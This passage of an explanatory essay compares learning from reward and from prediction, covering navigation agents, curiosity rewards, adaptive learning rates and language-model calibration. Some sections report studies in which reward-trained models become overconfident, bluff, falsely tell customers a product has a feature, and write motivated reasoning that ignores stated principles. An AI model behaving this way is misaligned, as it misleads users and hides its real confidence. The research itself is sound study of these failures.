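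The trained agents depended on memory. Without it, they almost never succeeded, and their performance improved with longer memory up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel. The memory also recorded collisions, although the agents had no sensor for them. Using the memory, a simple classifier identified whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Ten of the memory's 3,072 units were enough for 96%. An agent could detect a collision only from having tried to move forward and not moved as usual. Training by reward alone had therefore produced something close to a sensory prediction error in the network.

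Wijmans and colleagues then copied the memory of an agent that had finished its route into a second agent at the starting point. The second agent did far better than it would have without this memory, both on the same route and in the opposite direction. It also took shortcuts, skipping places where the first agent had wandered off or turned back, which shows that an agent could use the spatial information in the memory. The researchers could also decode surprisingly detailed maps of the open floor from the same memories.

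These results are strong evidence that a learner can form accurate beliefs without a loss for wrong predictions, since reward was the only training signal. When an agent entered a new house, reward wasn't among its inputs, so everything its memory held about the walls came from its own movements. Over many earlier attempts, it had learned through reward how to turn those movements into a useful memory.

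Varied training seems to have been essential. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house, with positions always measured from the same point, it memorised the shortest paths. It succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one. This fits the theorems about successful agents, in which an agent needs little knowledge to achieve a narrow set of goals but a great deal to achieve a wide one.

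Even the agents trained in many houses forgot their detours and kept only what mattered for reaching the goal. An agent that explored a side room and came back out could finish with no usable record of the room, though it would presumably have had a reason to keep one if its next goal had been there.

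## Reward as a guide to what is observed and how fast it is learned

An intrinsic reward, such as one based on how surprising an agent's observations are, can make the agent explore side rooms that don't lead to its goal.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two versions of this idea around 1990. In both, a controller separate from the world model learns from reward which actions to take. The earlier version rewards the controller for the model's prediction errors, so the controller seeks out situations that the model predicts badly. As the model learns to predict a situation, the errors and the reward shrink, and the controller moves on to other situations.

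Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, explains the flaw in this scheme. If part of the environment is random, the model's errors there never shrink, and the controller keeps going back for more. His later version rewards progress instead:

surprise reward = the model's error

progress reward = error before learning − error after learning

### A screen of random noise

Suppose a robot can look at either of two screens, each with 100 black or white pixels. One shows new random noise at each visit, so any prediction gets about 50 pixels wrong. The other always shows the same picture. The robot's model starts with 50 of the picture's pixels wrong and corrects 10 of them at each visit.

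| Visit | Noise: surprise | Noise: progress | Picture: surprise | Picture: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| 6 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After seeing each screen once, a robot rewarded for surprise prefers the noise, because the noise gives a reward of 50 and the picture gives 40. It then watches the noise indefinitely and never learns the rest of the picture. A robot rewarded for progress prefers the picture for five visits. After that, neither screen gives any reward, and the robot can look for something else to learn.

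Real progress is harder to measure than this, because the errors on the noise vary by chance. The robot might get 55 pixels wrong on one visit and 45 on the next without having learned anything. Schmidhuber therefore trained another network to estimate how large the model's errors would be, and rewarded the controller when this estimate improved. He tested the system in an artificial 100-state world that reacted to the agent partly at random. In the best case, the model's error on the predictable reactions fell 10 times faster than it did with random exploration. The experiment was small, but it measured the accuracy of the predictions directly.

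### Estimating what is left to learn

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from a broader goal, which is to reduce the model's errors on everything the agent has seen so far. Checking all of this after every step would take far too long, but most of the terms cancel. Suppose the error on one scene falls from 10 to 7, then to 5, then to 2. The improvements are 3, 2 and 3, which add up to 8, or simply the first error minus the last. The agent can therefore use

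reward = current error − error that would remain after training

This difference is 50 − 50 = 0 for the noise and 40 − 0 = 40 for the picture at the second visit. Schmidhuber's surprise reward equals this difference if we assume that no error would remain. A simple form of his progress reward uses the error after one more update in place of the error at the end of training.

The agent can't know the remaining error in advance, so Bhaskara and Wang train a small network, the critic, to estimate it. The critic only has to learn how hard each thing is to predict, which is easier than learning to predict it. In their experiment, its estimate for random noise came within 5% of the correct value after 400 of the 35,000 steps.

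The experiment used a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell always showed the same pattern. In the right half, the patterns changed at random on every visit. Each agent started in the right half, next to the border, and its world model learned to predict the pattern from the agent's position. The agents had the same kind of world model and differed only in their reward, which affected where they went. Bhaskara and Wang measured each model's average error on the 450 cells with fixed patterns. A model that predicted an even chance of black or white for every pixel would have an average error of 7.07.

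| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error | Time in the learnable half near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 | 43% |
| Surprise | 7.11 | About 0% |
| Progress over one update | 2.94 | 32% |
| Visiting rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 59% |
| Surprise above the critic's estimate | 1.86 | 71% |
| Surprise above the true noise level | 1.74 | 95% |

The agents rewarded for surprise went to the noise and learned almost nothing about the fixed patterns. Unexpectedly, the agents rewarded for progress did worse than agents that moved at random. A single update can look like progress even on noise. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a random pixel, where black is 0 and white is 1, and the pixel is white. An update raises the prediction to 0.6, which reduces the error on that pixel from 0.5 to 0.4. But the next pixel is just as likely to be black, which would give an error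 of 0.6, so the update hasn't made the model any better at predicting the noise.

This is weaker evidence against Schmidhuber's original system, because Bhaskara and Wang tested only the simpler form. The original rewarded changes in the *estimated* error, which should rise about as often as it falls once it roughly matches the noise level.

The time spent in the learnable half doesn't fully explain the results. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor result for rarely visited cells to the time those agents spent with the noise, but agents that moved at random spent even more time with the noise late in training and had learned much more. With a simpler critic that kept a separate estimate for each cell, the error was 1.91, although the agents spent only 32% of their late training in the learnable half. The order in which an agent visits the cells may also matter.

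The agents without reward still learned most of what there was to learn, so reward wasn't necessary here. The best practical reward reduced the final error by about a fifth compared with random movement, and the worst prevented nearly all learning. Random movement did well partly because the grid had no walls and the learnable half was next to the starting point. In a maze, an agent moving at random might rarely reach anything it could learn. Bhaskara and Wang have yet to test their method in larger environments.

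### Many kinds of curiosity in one agent

Keller and colleagues compared 24 intrinsic rewards using the same basic agent, DreamerV3. Nine reward curiosity, measured by the errors, uncertainty or progress of a predictor. Four reward the agent for reaching unusual situations. The other 11 reward it for having control, for example when its choices lead to results it can tell apart.

The researchers also compared three ways of training the agent's internal states. One reconstructs what the agent observes, another predicts the features of the next observation, and the third matches the features of the current observation. They blocked the gradients from the intrinsic rewards, so these rewards could change the world model only through the experience the agent collected. During exploration, they also blocked the gradients from the task rewards. A separate network learned to predict the task rewards,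 and a new actor could then train on the task inside the world model before the agent had pursued it in the real environment.

On 25 tasks of controlling simulated bodies, several of the rewards led to scores about as good as those of an agent trained on the task from the start. The exploring agents had taken a million steps, using readings from their joints instead of pictures. Craftax, a version of the game Crafter, was harder. After exploring from pictures for five million steps, the best agent reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task. Many of the rewards for unusual situations or control were no better than random exploration in Craftax.

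Simple surprise, which had failed badly on the grid, was the best reward in this Craftax test. The games probably contain nothing as endlessly unpredictable as a screen of noise. The agent also measured surprise in the world model's internal features instead of in pixels, which may have left out some irrelevant detail. Curiosity was the strongest of the three families overall and worked best with reconstruction, but the best combination varied between experiments. In a simulated kitchen, one curiosity reward produced an agent that could operate the microwave every time, but none of the 24 rewards produced one that could open the hinged cabinet.

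Exploration also helped agents that went on to practise the task. The best reward for this in Craftax was *Never Give Up*, which favours situations that differ from both the agent's recent experience and its lifetime experience. After 500,000 steps of practice, an agent that had explored with this reward scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. The agent that started from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to do as well. But the other agent had already explored for five million steps, so it used more experience in total. Exploration would reduce the total only if the agent could reuse the same model for enough other tasks.

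### What the scores can show about accuracy

Like the Dreamer experiments, this comparison measured scores, not the accuracy of predictions. The best Craftax agent might have stopped at 51% because of a bad model, an undiscovered part of the game or a poorly trained actor.

Another result shows why these explanations are hard to separate. Keller and colleagues froze the world model and varied how long they trained the new actor inside it. In Craftax, increasing this training from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the actor's initial scores, although the model's predictions hadn't changed. Increasing it to 500,000 updates didn't improve the initial scores further, and it made the agent considerably worse at learning from later experience. The researchers suggest that the model may predict familiar situations well but represent the steps needed for further progress poorly, so long training makes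 the actor settle into behaviour suited to situations the model already predicts well.

Higher scores after curious exploration are therefore good evidence that the agents collected useful experience, but only indirect evidence of accurate beliefs. Schmidhuber's experiment and the noisy grid tested beliefs more directly, though in much simpler worlds.

### Does curiosity count as valence?

Curiosity, like a reward for accurate forecasts, has valence in the functional sense, but it measures how well the agent predicts. An agent rewarded for surprise gets the same reward from an unexpected burn as from an equally unexpected sweet taste.

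The robot with two screens also shows that an error isn't good or bad in itself. When the robot gets 50 pixels wrong, the error is a loss for its world model to reduce and a reward for its controller to seek. Only the controller's use of the error has valence. The world model would make the same correction if the controller ignored the reward and chose its actions at random.

### A network with something at stake

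Reward might also change how fast a learner revises its beliefs. Suppose a network has learned to call a certain shape "zero", but the correct label changes to "nine". If each new example removes 10% of the old association, about 59% remains after five examples, compared with about 3% if each example removes half. A high learning rate helps when the facts change often, but in a stable world it can make the network overreact to unusual examples.

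In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built a network that adjusts its own learning rate. They were inspired by *homeostasis*, the process by which a living body keeps its internal state within the limits it needs to survive. They wanted the network to have something at stake, so they made its ability to learn depend on the objects it had to recognise.

The network learns to label pictures of handwritten digits from the correct labels. Its learning rate starts at 0.005. Once every 100 pictures, it can either "ingest" or reject the current digit. Ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 raises the learning rate by 0.0005, and ingesting one from 0 to 4 lowers it by the same amount. To decide, the program simulates two versions of the network learning from the last 100 pictures, one at the new rate and one at the old. It accepts the change only if the version at the new rate labels those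 pictures more accurately.

Man and colleagues then made the labels unreliable by repeatedly choosing two digits and swapping their labels. They compared the network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate changed at random, and ran each 20 times. They also repeated the experiment with pictures of clothing.

- With no swaps, the constant rate was the most accurate. The homeostatic network was only slightly worse, and this remained true up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data.
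- With 500 swaps per pass, or one for every 100 pictures, the constant-rate network fell almost to chance, which is 10% for ten labels. The homeostatic network kept improving.
- The network with the random rate soon became unstable, and its results varied widely between runs.

The homeostatic network also performed well when calm periods alternated with periods of frequent swaps. It raised its learning rate quickly when the swaps began but was slow to lower it afterwards, which may explain why it did relatively badly in some later calm periods.

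Vulnerability probably did not cause the improvement. Man and colleagues argue that if the network misidentifies a digit, it will also be wrong about how the digit will affect it. But in their published pseudocode, the effect depends on the label the network guesses, not on the actual digit. If it mistakes a 3 for an 8, the program tries a higher learning rate and keeps it only if accuracy on the recent pictures improves. The mistake affects which change the program tries, but it brings no separate penalty. Choosing at random between a higher and a lower rate could work just as well. The comparison with the random-rate network doesn't test this, because that network changed its rate without checking whether the change helped.

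The "need" in this experiment is also a measure of accuracy. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), a review of machines that regulate themselves, distinguishes internal variables that directly influence control from readings that a machine only records. The learning rate does influence the network, but the program sets it by counting correct labels. The labels therefore determine what the network learns, and the learning rate affects how fast it learns.

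*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) describes an agent with several separate needs. A wrong inference about meeting them moves the agent toward "its own oblivion", which it is supposed to register as distress. Such an agent would have much more reason to learn facts that affect its survival than to learn anything else. The claim that it would feel distress needs separate evidence.

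### Would an ordinary adjustable learning rate do as well?

Man and colleagues didn't compare their network with Adam, a widely used training method that adjusts the size of each correction. They argue that methods like Adam, which rely on momentum, carry over the direction of earlier corrections, which may be out of date once the labels have changed. This is a reasonable objection to momentum, but many methods adjust the learning rate without it.

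Some of these would probably do badly for another reason. RMSProp, for example, divides each correction by the typical size of recent ones. If the facts start to change faster and the errors double, RMSProp roughly halves its effective learning rate just when the learner needs a higher one. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) shows this in a simple task where the learner predicts a drifting number. RMSProp moved its learning rate in the wrong direction, while an older method called IDBD closely followed the best possible rate. IDBD does this without a simulated body or anything at stake, by raising the rate when successive corrections point the same way, which suggests that the learner is lagging behind.

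This weakness of RMSProp may not matter in every task. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) tested agents that had to make several changing predictions at once. It mainly used Autostep, which is derived from IDBD, but found qualitatively similar results with RMSProp.

*MetaGrad* (van Erven, 2021) describes a method even closer to the homeostatic network's way of choosing a learning rate. It uses several rates at once and gives more weight to those that have performed better on the data. It outperformed two standard methods on a range of prediction tasks. Its mathematical guarantees apply to simpler problems than training a network with several layers, so it might not do as well with swapped digits.

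An ordinary method for adjusting the learning rate might therefore match the homeostatic network, but this is untested. A fair experiment would give IDBD, MetaGrad and the homeostatic network the same pictures and swaps. It should also include a network that proposes changes at random but keeps only those that improve accuracy. If that network did as well as the homeostatic one, the benefit would come from checking accuracy, not from vulnerability.

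No one seems to have published a replication of the 2022 experiment. In *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks*, Hakim (2026) reports better accuracy and robustness from a network also called homeostatic, but this network works differently, using fixed thresholds to keep its activity and connections within limits. For example, it reduces the activity of overactive units by 5%. Its success therefore doesn't show whether a network learns better when its own ability to learn is at stake.

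## Language models trained first on prediction and then on reward

Most experiments with game-playing agents measure scores, which are only indirect evidence about beliefs. Language models answer factual questions, so researchers can check both the answers and the models' confidence in them against the truth. Developers also train these models on prediction first and reward later, which lets researchers compare the same network before and after reward training.

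In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model predicts each token in a huge collection of text from the tokens before it. Its loss is the negative of the logarithmic score, which is lowest on average when the model gives each possible token its true chance of coming next. The trained model is called a *base model*.

The second stage, *post-training*, turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers and the loss still measures prediction error. Reward comes next, in one of several forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects how much people like an answer. With verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the answer is right. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. DPO has valence in the functional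 sense because it strengthens the outputs that someone judged better, although it doesn't calculate a separate reward.

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant mixes the effect of reward with the effects of imitation and a chat format. Studies that test each training step separately, or change only the reward, give better evidence of reward's effect.

### What a model represents and what it states

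Researchers can estimate a model's confidence in several ways. They can read the probabilities it gives to the tokens of its answer, ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up, or ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. They can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input. These measures can disagree, and a model can give a false answer without holding a false belief.

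In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Its answers in three attempts were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Any one of these answers might make the model seem sure, but together they suggest that it had spread its probability over many dates, which is reasonable for a model that hasn't learned the right one.

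### Calibration after training on prediction

Training on prediction tends to produce calibrated probabilities even when developers don't aim for them. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on each of many questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. If we count only whether the top answer is right, the average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce it to about 0.673. Because this change is easy to make, training that reduces the loss should produce it.

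To make this correction, the model must be able to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. This is easy for the capital of France but hard for a long calculation. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that base models would be calibrated when they answered directly, but not necessarily when they reasoned step by step.

They ran more than 650 tests on models with between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters (the settings that training adjusts). For each question, they collected 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the smallest. Base models were underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems, so calibration can fail without any reward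 training. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but their confidence in it was much lower.

A calibrated model can still make many false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. A calibrated model that has not learned a birthday spreads probability over many dates, so any one date it writes is probably wrong.

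### Calibration after training on reward

The best-known early comparison of a model before and after reinforcement learning is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Its charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to separate the effects of imitation and reward. The base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained with DPO, a form of preference training, was much worse calibrated. This is good evidence that preference training caused most of the miscalibration in this model, though other models may differ.

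In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They measured a model's confidence in an answer as a kind of average of the probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. A model that is 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an error of 0.3. They also counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with at least 95% confidence.

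| Model | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 |

The post-trained models were also about 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate. A 10-point drop in accuracy can add about 0.1 to an overconfident model's calibration error, so most of the increase in calibration error came from higher confidence.

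Some of that confidence came from the chat format. Huang and colleagues retested three of the post-trained models by giving them plain text to complete, as they had done with the base models. These models still made between 4 and 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes inside the models account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts don't support this for every model. Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase in confident errors for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for LLaMA. The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction, because the counts differ between the two experiments. For Qwen3-8B, confident errors rose from 50 to 1,768 in one and from 92 to 924 in the other.

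*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites another effect of conversation, that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from a user. Imitation may also contribute. Huang and colleagues followed one LLaMA model through its training and found that supervised fine-tuning made it less uncertain about how to begin its answers. Preference training then widened the gap between its first choice and the alternatives.

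Asking a post-trained model the same question again often fails to reveal that it is unsure. Huang and colleagues collected ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error, and 68.4% of these errors were stable, meaning the model repeated the same false answer. They also tested whether variation in meaning between answers could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their score was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer looks more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The score was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for post-trained ones. Post-training seems to have changed the probabilities these models assign to answers, as well as how they express doubt.

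The researchers also converted the activity of each layer of Mistral-7B into probabilities for the next token. Confident wrong answers had almost no lead over the alternatives until roughly the last 15% of the layers. Confident right answers developed in much the same way, so this method gave no early sign of which answers were wrong.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards raise confidence

Rewarding a model for right answers discourages it from varying its answers. The same incentive leads the learner to say 100% when it believes a lion is 70% likely. If answer A is 70% likely to be right and answer B 30%, a model that gives them in those proportions is right 58% of the time, while one that always gives A is right 70% of the time. Reward training therefore pushes the model's probability of giving A toward 1, although A is no more likely to be right than before. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*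 (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, unless something else in the training rewards variety, a model can get the highest possible reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response.

After training on reward, the probability a model assigns to an answer partly reflects how often the model will give that answer, rather than how likely it is to be true. Similarly, someone who is 70% sure that the answer to an exam question is A should write A every time they take the exam. A higher probability therefore doesn't prove that the model has a false belief. But anyone who reads it as the model's confidence will be misled, and the model may give wrong answers to new questions just as consistently.

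Ma and colleagues observed this change in Qwen3-8B, which they trained with verifiable rewards on mathematics problems. On problems from a 2024 competition, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, while its accuracy improved by less. The part of its calibration error due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already badly overconfident before this training, so in this experiment reward made an existing problem worse.

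### Rewards for guessing

The usual way of marking answers also discourages a model from answering "I don't know". A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing is always better. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who tune their models for such tests train them to bluff. Their argument is mathematical, and they didn't test it by training models under different marking schemes.

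They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The 10% guess then earns 0.1 − 0.9 × 9 = −8 points on average, an 80% guess loses 1 point, and a 95% guess gains half a point. Answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above the target.

A model trained with a single target would learn only whether a probability is above one threshold, as in the example of the loss from fleeing a lion. It would have to learn the probability itself if the target varied between questions.

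### Adding calibration to the reward

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q, and used this reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the slope of the expected reward with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the expected reward is highest when the model states q = p. That maximum is p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model cannot raise its expected reward by choosing answers that are sure to be wrong.

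The logarithmic score, although proper, would fail here. A model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and receive 0. If it gave an answer with a 50% chance of being right and honestly stated 50% confidence, it would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average.

Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which ask a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They also tested it on six other sets of questions.

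| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and gave almost the same accuracy as the ordinary reward. It helped less on the other tests, but the model still did much better on them than the base model.

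The base model's large error is consistent with the results of Nakkiran and colleagues, who counted how often a model gave each answer. Damani and colleagues instead asked the model to state its chance of being right as a percentage, which pretraining doesn't specifically teach.

The model trained only for right answers seems to have stated near-certainty almost every time. Its calibration error was 0.37, which is what a model would get if it always stated 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time. Its stated confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with a score of 0.50. The probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answers scored 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly better than the 0.69 for the calibration-trained model's stated confidence, but only 0.60 on the other tests. The network therefore still carried information about which answers were likely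 to be wrong, but its stated confidence didn't reflect it.

Ma and colleagues found that a calibration reward can reduce accuracy. They argue that in an overconfident model, changes that improve accuracy tend to conflict with changes that improve calibration. This is compatible with the result that a model earning the highest possible reward is both accurate and calibrated, because training may not reach that point. Their method rewards the reasoning tokens and the stated-confidence tokens separately. It scores confidence partly against the model's success rate over several attempts at the same problem, so six successes in eight attempts suggest a confidence of about 75%. Across five sets of mathematics problems, the method lowered Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary reward training.

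Lower calibration error doesn't always mean more informative confidence. A person who gives every pan a 30% chance of being hot can be well calibrated without being able to tell which pans are hot. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with three calibration rewards, including those of Damani and colleagues and Ma and colleagues. During training, calibration error fell, but stated confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models tried few different confidence values for each question, so there were few alternatives to reinforce. Adding an earlier training stage that encouraged more varied values improved both measures.

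Like the logarithmic score used as a reward, all these calibration rewards measure prediction error.

### Claims that please the customer

Rewarding a model for pleasing people can widen the gap between what it claims and what it represents as true more than rewarding it for being right does. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as statements made without regard to whether they are true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in models acting as shopping assistants, using 1,200 scenarios in which a customer wants a particular feature, such as a phone with 5G. Each scenario had three versions, in which the assistant was given information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it lacked the feature, or no information about the feature. The table shows how often LLaMA-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after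 reinforcement learning from human feedback.

| What the model knew | Claims before | Claims after |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, and more than 80% of the later responses earned the highest rating. A reward given at that point can't include the customer's disappointment when the product arrives, so that disappointment never reaches the learner, just as the penalty for failing to notice a lion never does.

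To find out whether the models had come to believe their claims, Liang and colleagues asked them multiple-choice questions about the feature and used the probability of the answer as a measure of belief. They then calculated

index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between a model's beliefs and its claims. If a model claims that every product has the feature regardless of what it believes, the index is close to 1. The index is close to 0 for an honest model, and also for one that always claims the opposite of what it believes, because in both cases the claims depend on the beliefs. After the reward training, the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth, and not so much confused about what it was.

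The multiple-choice answer is also an output of the trained model, so it is only indirect evidence of what the model believes. But if the training had changed beliefs and claims together, the correlation between them might not have weakened. The experiment is better evidence about claims than about lasting knowledge, because the scenario given to the models specified whether the product had the feature.

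### Reasoning that follows the reward

Reward can also shape the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in five settings. In two of them, the model chose between a safe option with a guaranteed result and a risky option that might turn out better or worse. One setting rewarded the safe choice and the other rewarded the risky one. In two more, the model chose between a smaller immediate payoff and a larger delayed one, and again each setting rewarded a different choice. The fifth rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests.

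The researchers then gave each model a list of principles that conflicted with its training. In one example, a model trained to be safe had to choose between a garden that might contain hidden treasures and a bamboo grove that certainly contained several useful items. Its list favoured seeking the highest potential payoff and accepting risk. The model chose the grove and cited the principle of maximising payoff as support, on the grounds that the items there were certain. A model trained to take risks made the opposite mistake, acknowledging a principle that favoured safety but then justifying the risk by the possible reward.

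Another language model rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). Over ten rounds of training, the average rating rose in all five settings as the models increasingly ignored their principles. This happened whether training rewarded safe or risky choices, so the reasoning followed the rewarded choice rather than a general preference for safety or risk.

This resembles the motivated reasoning that Alexander attributes to misplaced reinforcement. The preference model scored complete responses, so training could strengthen the reasoning along with the choice. But the reasoning may not reflect what led the model to its choice, and the experiment didn't measure the model's underlying probabilities. In four of the settings, the researchers also asked the model for its preferred answer before it considered the principles. This increased motivated reasoning, but motivated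 reasoning also increased meaningfully during training without that step.

### When the reward measures prediction

A developer can also turn prediction into a reward, for example by giving a model a point whenever it guesses the next word of a text correctly. The text would still determine which guesses were correct. But as with other right-or-wrong rewards, training would no longer push the model to give each word an accurate probability.

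Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method, which Yu and colleagues had developed for agents, in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* A language model is given its situation and an action, then predicts in words what it will observe next. Its reward is the similarity between this description and the real observation. The reward is a single number, but it measures sensory prediction error, so the model can learn about the world from it even though it doesn't measure whether the outcome was good for the agent's task.

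Che and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for accurate predictions in two text-based environments, ALFWorld (household tasks such as heating an apple) and ScienceWorld (simple science tasks). The share of correct predictions rose from 45.75% to 57.00% in ALFWorld and from 36.67% to 71.67% in ScienceWorld. Reward can therefore improve predictions considerably when it depends on their accuracy.

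They also tested a method that learns from the consequences of actions without reward. One copy of the model, the teacher, is given what happened next, and another copy is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token of the description. In ALFWorld, 59.10% of this method's predictions were correct, slightly more than with the reward method. The two methods use the same observations and differ mainly in whether the correction is one number for the whole description or a set of probabilities for each token.

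### False targets and random rewards

Better predictions explained little of the improvement in the agents' performance. Che and colleagues tested this by replacing each true observation with a real observation from a different situation, while keeping the training procedure the same. In another version, a coin toss decided the reward, so it contained no information about the environment or the model's answer. The table shows the results in ALFWorld when the agent could choose from a list of possible actions.

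| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed in a single attempt | Tasks completed at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% |
| Reward for true observations | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% |
| Reward for mismatched observations | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% |
| Random reward | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% |

The model trained on mismatched observations predicted much worse than the untrained model but completed three times as many tasks when given one attempt at each. Its improvement was about nine tenths of what true observations produced. Even random rewards produced most of that improvement. The result was similar when a model learned from a teacher instead of from reward. It completed 29.29% of tasks with true observations and 26.69% with mismatched ones.

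Changes in how the models acted probably explain much of this. Before reward training, the model failed to carry out any action on 63% of its steps because, for example, it wrote the command incorrectly or the action was impossible. After reward training, this fell to between 14% and 20%. The trained models also considered more alternatives and spent much less time repeating the same steps. A model can improve in these ways without learning what its actions cause.

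Correct information still helped the agents choose well in a single attempt when they had the list. Without the list, the model trained on true observations completed 8.95% of tasks, compared with about 14% for the other two reward-trained models and almost none for the untrained one. Che and colleagues found that this model made the best predictions of the three but wrote more actions that failed.

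These results are strong evidence that a model's success after training on predictions doesn't show that the predictions caused it. They are weaker evidence that accurate predictions rarely help, because all the text experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model. A web-browsing test found a smaller benefit from random rewards, but it used a related vision model of the same size. Che and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues. Training a model to predict the true state of a Rubik's cube improved its internal representation of the cube, and models with better representations gained more from later reward training.

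## What the distinction means for design

Developers who want a system to form accurate beliefs and also pursue goals have to decide which parts to train with reward. Yann LeCun would give an agent a fixed measure of discomfort and a separate world model that learns by prediction. Steven Byrnes thinks the brain has a similar division and expects future AI to have it too, though he considers such AI dangerous. Yoshua Bengio proposes a system that makes forecasts and doesn't pursue reward.

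| Design | Learns from prediction errors | Learns from reward | What designers fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's architecture | Perception and world model | Critic | Intrinsic cost |
| Byrnes's brain-like design | World model | Value function | Reward function |
| Scientist AI (Bengio) | Theories and answers | Nothing | Training objective |

### A fixed cost beside a learned model

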